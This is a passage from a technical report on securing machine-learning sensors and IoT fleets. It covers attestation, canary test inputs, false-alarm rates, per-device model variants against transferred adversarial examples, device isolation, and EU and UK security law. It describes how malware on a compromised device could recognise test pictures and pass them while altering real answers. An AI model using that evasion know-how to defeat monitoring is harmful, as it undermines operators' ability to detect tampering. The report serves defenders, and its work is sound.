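The result applies to one moment, and an attacker can alter the device a second later. That moment may also be earlier than it seems, because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, a device may measure its software at start-up and sign the measurement much later. A doorbell that restarts twice a year could put a fresh signature on a measurement five months old. Malware that exists only in working memory may never appear in a hash of the flash. Measuring again before each report helps detect altered files, and an occasional restart removes malware held only in memory until the attacker returns.

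Attestation may also omit part of the hardware. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the processor reveals nothing about the accelerator attached to it. RFC 9334 allows each part of a device to produce its own evidence and a lead part to collect it, but a cheap accelerator may have no key to sign with. The next best option is for the main processor to hash the weights immediately before loading them into the accelerator, although an attacker who can change data on the connection between the two chips could still replace the weights.

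Even a perfect measurement doesn't show that a particular answer came from the approved model. Malware could leave the model untouched and change its output from "person" to "no person" afterwards. On one kind of microcontroller, VECODI's signed proof of execution shows that the answer did come from the approved model.

Approved software can also be harmful. The TV boxes from Videostrong might have passed an attestation run by their manufacturer, because the manufacturer would have supplied the approved values.

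### Test inputs with known answers

An operator can also test how a device behaves. The server sends a picture, the device runs its model on the picture, and the server checks the answer. Oesch and colleagues call such pictures canary inputs.

To find a device with an altered model, the server should compare the device's scores with the approved model's scores for the same pictures, including those the approved model gets wrong. Quantized models use integer arithmetic, so two healthy devices with the same software should give identical scores, and a single difference is strong evidence of a fault or tampering. Comparing only labels is a much weaker test, because a model with a backdoor gives the usual label for nearly every picture.

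Comparing a device's answers with the reference model's cannot find a backdoor that the manufacturer released by mistake, because both models have it. Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs most important in this case, since signatures and attestation would accept the model. The server has to compare the device's answers with the correct ones instead, and the model's ordinary errors make the result less clear. No finite set of test pictures can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to test.

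Software on a compromised device may also recognise the test. If the operator reuses 1,000 pictures, malware can store an 8-byte fingerprint and a 2-byte answer for each in 10 KB. If the pictures are new every time, the attacker has to keep the whole original model on the device, and there may not be room for it. But test pictures arrive by radio and real ones through the lens, so malware can also leave the answers to test pictures unchanged and alter only the answers to real ones. An attacker who has extracted the model can also work out the correct answers.

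A test through the sensor is harder for malware to recognise. When somebody presses a doorbell's button, a person is almost certainly in front of the camera, so the doorbell should report one. This test costs nothing and needs no special picture. Malware could still pass it by reporting people correctly only when someone presses the button, and miss a burglar, who would not press it. To test a pump sensor, a technician can attach a small shaker during a routine visit.

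### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 devices, of which 10 are compromised. A test detects 95% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. It raises

0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 99,990 ≈ 9.5 + 100 = 109.5

alarms, of which only 8.7% are real. The test is a good one, but healthy devices outnumber compromised ones by 10,000 to 1. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 9.1%, whereas fewer false alarms make a large difference:

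| Healthy devices wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90% |

If the test runs every day and a technician's visit costs $150, visiting the falsely flagged devices costs about $5.5 million a year. The first response therefore has to be automatic and cheap, such as a second test of a different kind. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, about nine real alarms remain and almost all the false ones disappear, but one compromised device in ten is missed. Errors are often related, however. If half of the false alarms come from a problem that triggers both tests, such as a weak battery, 50 false alarms remain and only 15% of the remaining alarms are real.

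Hash comparisons rarely produce random false alarms, but a single mistake can occasionally cause many at once. If someone releases version 8 and forgets to add its hash to the approved values, every updated device will fail the check. A sudden wave of identical alarms may be the result of such a mistake, but it could also be an attack on the update system, so a person should review it before the server acts. A few alarms from devices on the same street also deserve attention, because someone may be physically tampering with them one by one.

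### One extracted model against the rest of the fleet

Adversarial examples made with a model extracted from one device also fool other devices running the same model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, from October 2026, tests a defence called VeilNN, which gives each user a different version of the model. To make each version, VeilNN adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, slightly changes the weights, and splits, merges or inserts layers.

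The researchers used several kinds of image model, from simple networks to a vision transformer. They made adversarial pictures on each version and counted how often these fooled the other versions. In a comparison with existing defences, they gradually allowed the attacker larger changes to each picture:

| Defence | Attacks that failed, from small to large changes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, same model everywhere | 0% throughout |
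| Random variation inside the model | 5.2% at most |
| Retraining for each device | 44.3% to 29.8% |
| VeilNN | 56.9% to 35.3% |

Adversarial training still has some use, despite the result in the first row. An attacker with the exact model can search until an attack works, and the same attack then works on identical devices. Random variation failed for a similar reason. It stopped the attacker less than 1% of the time when the attacker had ten attempts per picture.

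Across five attack methods, VeilNN stopped 49.19% of attacks on average. An attacker who had one device's version of the model succeeded against other versions in 45.51% of cases, compared with 80.03% for an attacker who had the original model. The paper reports in one sentence that accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 2.5%, and in another that it fell by 3.29% on average.

A companion study by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Mind Your Boundaries*, reports a better result with a simpler method. It treats each row of weights as a length *m* and a direction **d**, and adds random noise **n** to the direction only:

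**w**′ = *m*(**d** + **n**) / ‖**d** + **n**‖.

Keeping the length preserves most of the ordinary accuracy. The new direction moves the boundary between two answers, where adversarial examples lie. On average, 68.68% of attacks failed, but when the attacker had the original model, at most 45.99% failed, even with the strongest noise.

The two averages are not comparable. In the companion study, an attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, while in the VeilNN study any wrong answer counts. A person detector has only one possible wrong answer, so the VeilNN figure is probably the better guide for a doorbell. Neither study used microcontrollers. The companion study tested 16-bit models, which lost little protection, but most TinyML models use 8 bits.

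### Whether to give devices different models

In principle, using different models across a fleet limits the damage when secure boot and encryption have failed and an attacker has extracted a model. But models with different weights can still share weaknesses, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a Google model that identifies file types. An attack that worked 90% of the time on the attacker's own copy worked 35% of the time on a copy retrained from a different random start. The success rate rose back towards 90% as the attacker trained more substitute models and built attacks that fooled all of them at once. The attacker trained these substitutes on similar data and didn't need captured devices to make them, so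 a well-equipped attacker may not need to capture more doorbells.

Reported results are much better against a weaker attacker, who can query a copy of the model but not read its weights. Against such an attacker, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, reduced the success rate of copied attacks on a road-sign model to 0.5%, compared with 6.5% for independently trained copies. This result applies only while a device's memory protection prevents the attacker from extracting the model.

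Hardly anyone has measured how protection falls as the attacker captures more devices. The two October studies did not test this. In a preliminary test in the road-sign study, several buyers combined their copies, and protection declined gradually. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) treats this kind of collusion as a distinct attack.

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues come closest to a full measurement in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024). They considered an owner who replaces a model each time it leaks, and trained each version on different extra data so that the versions would differ. On a ten-category image task, attacks built on one leaked version fooled a different version 19% of the time on average. Attacks built on all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter that recognised attacks made from earlier versions cut this to 22.5%.

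A real fleet might do worse, because Ding and colleagues chose each new version from a pool of 50 as the one that best resisted attacks built from the leaked versions. A manufacturer with thousands of devices already in use cannot choose that way. Oesch and colleagues have asked for an experiment that is still missing, in which researchers would extract 1, 2, 5 and 10 models from a fleet, build the best attack from each set, and try it on devices the attacker has not seen.

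The extra work is easier to estimate. Training the pool of 50 took 50 times as long as training one version. Adding noise avoids the extra training, but the manufacturer still has to test every version, because a few units can miss many visitors even when the average is good. The server also needs the approved hash and the expected test answers for each version.

Updates are the largest obstacle to giving each device a different model over a slow radio. A broadcast that reaches 1,000 sensors in 20 hours works only if they all need the same file. Sending a common model and having each device add its own noise would make broadcasting possible again, but any captured device could then reveal the original model, which is what the attacker most wants.

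A compromise is to make a few versions and divide the fleet among them. With *V* versions in equal numbers, an attacker who extracts one model fools

1/*V* + (1 − 1/*V*) × 0.455

of the fleet, if VeilNN's figure applies. This is 73% with two versions, 52% with eight and 46% with 100. Eight versions therefore bring most of the benefit, and broadcasting them takes about a week instead of 20 hours. The attacker can undo much of this by capturing a device from each group.

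On this evidence, running different models on different devices is worth considering for a product that attackers have a strong reason to fool, once each device has its own keys. For an ordinary doorbell, halving the attack's success rate is a modest benefit, because an attacker can try more than one picture. If three different pictures each had an independent 45.5% chance of working, at least one would work 84% of the time.

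### Isolating, repairing and replacing a device

Recovery has four steps, and their order matters:

1. **Isolate.** The server lets the device reach only the repair service. The gateway blocks its other connections, since malware would ignore an instruction to stay quiet.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** The server refuses the device's everyday certificate and any key the device could have revealed. It keeps accepting the factory certificate, but only for repair. If it cancelled both, the device could not log in to fetch clean software.
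3. **Reinstall.** The device restarts from its boot ROM, installs a version without the flaw and passes a new attestation. Only then does it make a new everyday key.
4. **Replace.** If the attacker may have copied the factory key, or the device fails attestation again, a technician exchanges it.

Reinstalling the same software version leaves the device open to the same attack, and reinstalling any version destroys evidence. When several devices show the same symptoms, the operator should collect one or two untouched as evidence and repair the others. Withdrawing a device's credentials stops it from receiving future updates and keys, but neither this nor reinstalling takes back model weights the attacker already has.

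Malware may also block restarts so that no update can remove it, which would let an attacker hold a whole fleet to ransom. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives a fresh, favourable attestation result. The timer needs a long time limit, because otherwise an hour-long outage at the verifier would restart every device. Since a forced restart interrupts the device's work, the timer suits a pump sensor better than a heart monitor.

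Automatic isolation also needs a limit. If the server could isolate at most 20 devices a day without human approval, a wrong list of hashes would not disconnect 100,000 of them. But in a real attack on thousands of devices, the server would have to wait for approval to isolate most of them, so someone has to be on call.

### When disconnecting does more harm

Oesch and colleagues warn that cutting off a drone or heart monitor that turns out to be healthy may do as much damage as an attacker would. The alarm figures make this more precise. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, disconnecting makes sense when

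*p* × harm of leaving a compromised device connected > (1 − *p*) × harm of disconnecting a healthy one.

With *p* at 8.7%, the first harm must be more than 10.5 times the second. A doorbell that may be leaking video from someone's home easily meets this condition, because a healthy doorbell loses little in an hour offline. A heart monitor seldom does if disconnecting it means nobody receives its alarm. A second test that raises *p* to 50% reduces the required ratio to one, so it is worth waiting a few minutes for that test before interrupting a patient's monitor.

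RFC 9334 mentions reduced access and repair as alternatives to taking a device out of service. The server can keep receiving a suspect monitor's alarms while refusing its other requests, and the hospital can send a replacement before switching the old one off.

An offline device poses a different problem, since it has not failed a check but simply cannot take one. Treating silence as guilt would disable every sensor in a warehouse. A reasonable policy lets the device go on with work that keeps people safe or affects only itself, and withholds anything that gives it power over other systems:

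| Device | May continue offline | Has to wait for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor | Measuring and storing readings | Stopping the pump by itself |
| Doorbell | Ringing | Unlocking the door |
| Heart monitor | Measuring and sounding its own alarm | Changing treatment settings |
| Drone in flight | Returning and landing | Starting another mission |

A compromised device will not obey the limits in the last column, so something else has to enforce them. If the pump has a separate safety cut-out, its controller can ignore stop commands from a sensor that has no recent attestation result. The door lock can likewise ignore commands from the doorbell, and the ground station can withhold the drone's next mission. Where no other system is involved, only protected code on the device can enforce the limit.

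How long a device may stay offline should depend on its normal use. A sensor on a cargo ship may be out of contact for weeks, but someone should check a hospital monitor that has been silent for an hour. When a device reconnects, it should pass attestation before it receives new keys. The server can still accept readings the device stored while offline, but should mark them as unverified so that a doctor who sees an alarming one knows to repeat the measurement with another instrument.

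## Testing the product and meeting legal requirements

Attestation can show that a deployed device runs the approved software, but someone must first decide whether to approve that software. The reviewer may be an employee, a large customer or an outside laboratory. Reviewers usually receive documents that mostly describe what the developer intended, but results from tests that the product could have failed are more useful.

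### What a reviewer should ask for

Take a battery-powered vibration sensor that warns a factory when a pump is failing. It runs an 8-bit model on a microcontroller, reports by radio and should last ten years. An acceptance table for it could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Evidence | Pass condition | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | It names assets, attackers, budgets and exclusions, and every claim has a test | It covers attackers on the network but not someone who steals a sensor |
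| Component list | The build system generates it for this release, including the inference runtime, the libraries inside the chipmaker's kit and the model's hash | Someone typed it by hand for an earlier release |
| Debug ports | Every production unit refuses connections through the debug port and the serial bootloader | An engineer checked one prototype, or the factory left out the connector but not the live contacts |
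| Failed updates | The sensors recover from 1,000 power cuts at random moments and refuse old, altered and wrong-product images | The tester cut the power only during the download, while the old version was still intact |
| Credentials | Secrets copied from one sensor do not work for any other | Each sensor has its own password, but all share an API key |
| Physical attacks | A laboratory with three sensors, 20 working days and a million traces cannot recover the model's key | The laboratory tested the chip's encryption circuit, but the firmware decrypts the model in software |
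| Robustness | The 8-bit model on the production board misses at most 2% of failing pumps under the listed attacks | The developer tested the 32-bit model on a PC |
| Battery drain | The sensor can still raise an alarm after a day of forced wake-ups | The developer measured only normal use |

Each test report should give the hash of the firmware and model the laboratory tested, so that the reviewer can match the result to the release. A retrained model needs new robustness results even if the firmware has not changed. Oesch and colleagues add that a claim of physical protection should list the attacks the laboratory tried, those the design counters and those the manufacturer ruled out of scope. A pass in the standard leakage test means little unless the report also gives the number of traces used.

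The number of trials matters too. If *n* independent trials all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If twenty sampled sensors all have closed debug ports, as many as one in seven of the rest could still have an open one. Testing every unit at the end of the production line removes this doubt and takes seconds. For power failures during updates, 1,000 recoveries without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 sensors could still lose three in each fleet-wide update if the power fails on 1% of them.

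The robustness report should separate missed failures from false alarms, because a factory can tolerate some false alarms. It should also cover physical attacks, such as a shaker fixed to the pump's housing.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection sold in the EU. It applies to a fitness wristband but not to a hospital's heart monitor, because medical devices have their own rules. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and most of the others start on 11 December 2027.

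A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the notification. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers report once, through a shared platform, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

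These duties also cover products sold before the act. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adds that the duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, and the act does not require it to search its old products for flaws, so a manufacturer that doesn't search will have little to report.

From December 2027, a product must not go on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its manufacturer must handle new ones throughout a support period. This period must reflect how long people will use the product, so the pump sensor needs about ten years of support. The minimum is five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years.

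A ten-year support period should influence the choice of radio and battery, because five full updates at LoRaWAN's slowest rate would drain a coin cell. The act also requires security updates to be separate from new functions where technically feasible. A manufacturer that releases firmware and model as a tested pair can still comply by releasing the repaired firmware with the old model.

The act requires a machine-readable component list covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". If the chipmaker's development kit is the top-level component, a list could meet that minimum and still omit the copy of FatFs inside the kit, so a reviewer should ask for the full list.

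The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities and assessment bodies to use it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026). It contains 67 examples and flowcharts, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, so it is a better starting point for a small company than the act itself.

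Some products face stricter assessment, including home security cameras, health-monitoring wristbands and microcontrollers with security functions. A finished product does not face stricter assessment just because its chip does. The maker of the pump sensor can therefore probably assess its own product, even if the chipmaker needed an outside laboratory to assess the chip.

### Other rules and standards

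EU rules on radio equipment have included cybersecurity since 1 August 2025. A manufacturer that follows the EN 18031 standards can assess its own product, subject to restrictions that the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* explains. An outside body must assess any product that lets its owner go without a password. The same applies to equipment that handles money and falls under the standard's section on updates, because the Commission considers none of the listed update methods sufficient alone.

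The UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) took effect on 29 April 2024. They apply to consumer products, so they don't cover a sensor sold only to factories. The IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) lists four duties: unique, hard-to-guess passwords, a way to report flaws, a published minimum update period and a statement of compliance. Fines can reach £10 million.

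The UK rules require the manufacturer to state an update period with an end date but set no minimum length. Their definition of a password also excludes cryptographic keys and API keys. A camera maker could therefore satisfy the password rule and still put the same API key in every camera, which may be the most serious weakness in Flock's design.

Two voluntary standards come from ETSI, a European standards body. EN 303 645 is a baseline for consumer devices, and meeting its relevant provisions is one way to comply with the UK regulations. It makes exceptions for devices too small to update, but their makers should publish the reason and a replacement plan. EN 304 223 is a baseline for AI systems. It covers protecting models and training data, recording hashes of model files, testing before release and checking whether a model's outputs could help someone reconstruct it. It is the only document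 discussed here that was written for machine learning, but it is meant for organisations building any kind of AI system and sets no tests for microcontrollers.

*IoT Product Cybersecurity Guidelines for the Federal Government* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how US federal agencies should choose connected products. The comment period ended on 24 August. The draft covers the whole product, including its app and cloud service, which makes sense after a breach like Verkada's. An agency lists what it needs, compares this with what the product offers, and decides whether each gap is harmless, can be filled by something else, or rules the product out. For a small sensor, a gateway might supply the missing protection.

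| Rules | Updates | Passwords | Disclosure of flaws | Machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | For the whole support period, usually at least five years | Access control, but no specific password rule | Public policy, contact address and reports to authorities | Not named in the main security requirements, but a separate article covers high-risk AI |
| EN 18031 | A secure update method | The owner must not be able to go without one | No general duty to run a reporting process | Not covered |
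| UK regulations | A stated period of any length | Unique or chosen by the user | Published contact | Not covered |
| EN 303 645 | Secure updates, with allowances for very small devices | Unique or chosen by the user | Published policy | Not covered |
| EN 304 223 | Security updates, with new tests after major changes | No rule on default passwords | Published policy | Covered throughout |
| NIST draft | Agencies ask how the maker delivers fixes | No fixed rule, but default passwords that nobody can change count as a weakness | Agencies judge the maker's process and record | Not covered |

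### What a certificate covers

PSA Certified, a scheme that Arm founded with several testing laboratories, has three main levels. At Level 1, the applicant answers a questionnaire and a laboratory checks the answers. At Level 2, the laboratory spends about 25 days attacking the chip's root of trust, mainly through software. Level 3 allows about 35 days and adds physical attacks such as voltage glitches and power measurements. A chip with a Level 2 certificate may therefore still be vulnerable to the glitches that Saß and colleagues used.

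SESIP, a method for evaluating the security of chips and other parts of connected products, has five levels. The first is a self-assessment. At the second, testers attack the part without inside knowledge, and at the third they also study its source code. The fourth and fifth assume increasingly capable attackers. SESIP rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, which are close to the resources a good threat model specifies for an attacker.

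A time limit makes certificates affordable, but the hardest attacks can take longer than the limit to find. Muench needed several months to develop the attack on the RP2350's USB bootloader. A certification laboratory has experienced staff and access to the design, so it might have found the attack faster, but a 35-day test could easily have missed it.

Both schemes concentrate on the chip and its basic software, partly because of cost, although PSA Certified also offers Level 1 for finished devices. If a laboratory charges $2,000 a day, 35 days cost $70,000. That is less than a cent per chip for ten million chips, but $14 per sensor for 5,000 pump sensors. Buying a certified chip is therefore sensible, but the sensor's maker can still leave the debug port open or put the same key in every unit. A reviewer should read the certificate's scope and check that the firmware uses the chip in the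 configuration the laboratory tested.

### Costs and effects

Manufacturers' main objection to the Cyber Resilience Act has been the shortage of assessors. In 2023, the heads of Siemens, Ericsson and other companies warned that the shortage could block supply chains as the pandemic had. Small manufacturers also pay more per device, because documentation and testing cost about the same for 5,000 devices as for five million.

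Dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour deadline for a different reason, warning in a 2023 open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final act reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The early warning requires little technical detail, the 72-hour notification requires only the general nature of the flaw, and the response team that first receives the report can delay passing it on in exceptional cases. Small companies also face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

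Regulators argue that buyers cannot see whether a device is secure and often are not the ones harmed when it isn't. The owner of a TV box in the Kimwolf botnet may notice nothing while attackers use the box against somebody else. The Commission estimated when it proposed the act in 2022 that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, about 2% of the affected market's turnover, and that fewer incidents would save €180 to €290 billion a year. The savings depend on how many incidents the act would prevent, which nobody could measure in advance.

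Some evidence suggests that manufacturers have changed their behaviour. In the IoT Security Foundation's yearly counts, the share of consumer-device makers with a public policy for reporting flaws rose from about a tenth in 2018 to just over a third in 2024. The rise began before the UK law took effect in 2024, and having such a policy does not itself make a device harder to attack.

The UK regime relies on the manufacturer's own declaration and requires no outside test, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The law firm CMS says the regulator, OPSS, has so far taken a "proportionate and pragmatic" approach to cybersecurity. OPSS groups its published actions from October 2025 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for cybersecurity. It may be settling cases privately, but manufacturers have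 little public evidence that ignoring the rules would lead to enforcement.

The UK government also commissioned a study, DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, to examine manufacturers' compliance before the law took effect. Such a study can provide a baseline, but to find out whether the law improved products, researchers would have to buy and test similar devices from before and after it took effect.

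### Why compliance says little about the model

A unique password, signed updates and a well-run reporting process do not stop a thief from copying a doorbell's machine-learning model. The thief can feed the doorbell 50,000 pictures and train an imitation on its answers, all while using the doorbell as intended. These measures also do not prevent a sticker from hiding a person from the camera.

The Cyber Resilience Act could cover some attacks on models, because its requirements depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. It protects the confidentiality of data, "personal or other", which could include model weights. A manufacturer would have to address model theft if its assessment lists it as a risk, but might not have to if the assessment omits it. The act also defines an actively exploited flaw as one used without the system owner's permission. On a literal reading, a competitor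 who buys a doorbell and copies its weights is the owner, so the theft may not trigger the act's 24-hour reporting requirement.

High-risk AI systems must also comply with the EU's AI Act, which lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. A high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act is treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's general requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires. It must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. Neither law specifies how large a change to an image the model must withstand or how many queries someone trying to copy it may make, so two manufacturers can run very different tests and both declare compliance.

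### Comparing published defences

A developer who wants to go beyond the legal minimum has trouble choosing a defence. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for comparing defences on edge devices, and existing evaluations use measures that can't be converted into one another. The TEESlice paper reports the accuracy of a stolen copy, the ShuffleV paper reports the number of traces needed per weight, and the VECODI paper reports the lines of trusted code. The three evaluations also used different models and hardware, so their results don't show which defence would delay the same thief longest.

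Oesch and colleagues propose that every evaluation report how closely the stolen model matches the original, how often attacks succeed, how many queries or traces and how much effort they need, and how much overhead the defence adds. They also want tests of combined defences, since two measures that each work alone may not add to each other's protection against an attacker who adapts to both. For example, shuffling and random delays both disturb the timing of a power measurement, so a method that realigns the traces could weaken both.

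MLPerf Tiny, a public benchmark, already provides part of a common test. It gives developers standard small models for tasks such as detecting people and unusual machine sounds, and measures accuracy, speed and energy. Researchers could run each defence with those models on the same inexpensive board, give every attacker the same budget, and plot the quality of the stolen model against the number of traces or queries. Most laboratories could afford this, though results from one board might not hold for another chip.

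A shared benchmark can also mislead if it includes only one attack. In Costa and Pinto's experiments, adversarial training helped an 8-bit model far more against AutoAttack than against a Carlini–Wagner attack. A ranking based on AutoAttack alone would have made the defence look like a success. The benchmark should therefore score each defence by its worst result, and its organisers should add new attacks as researchers publish them.
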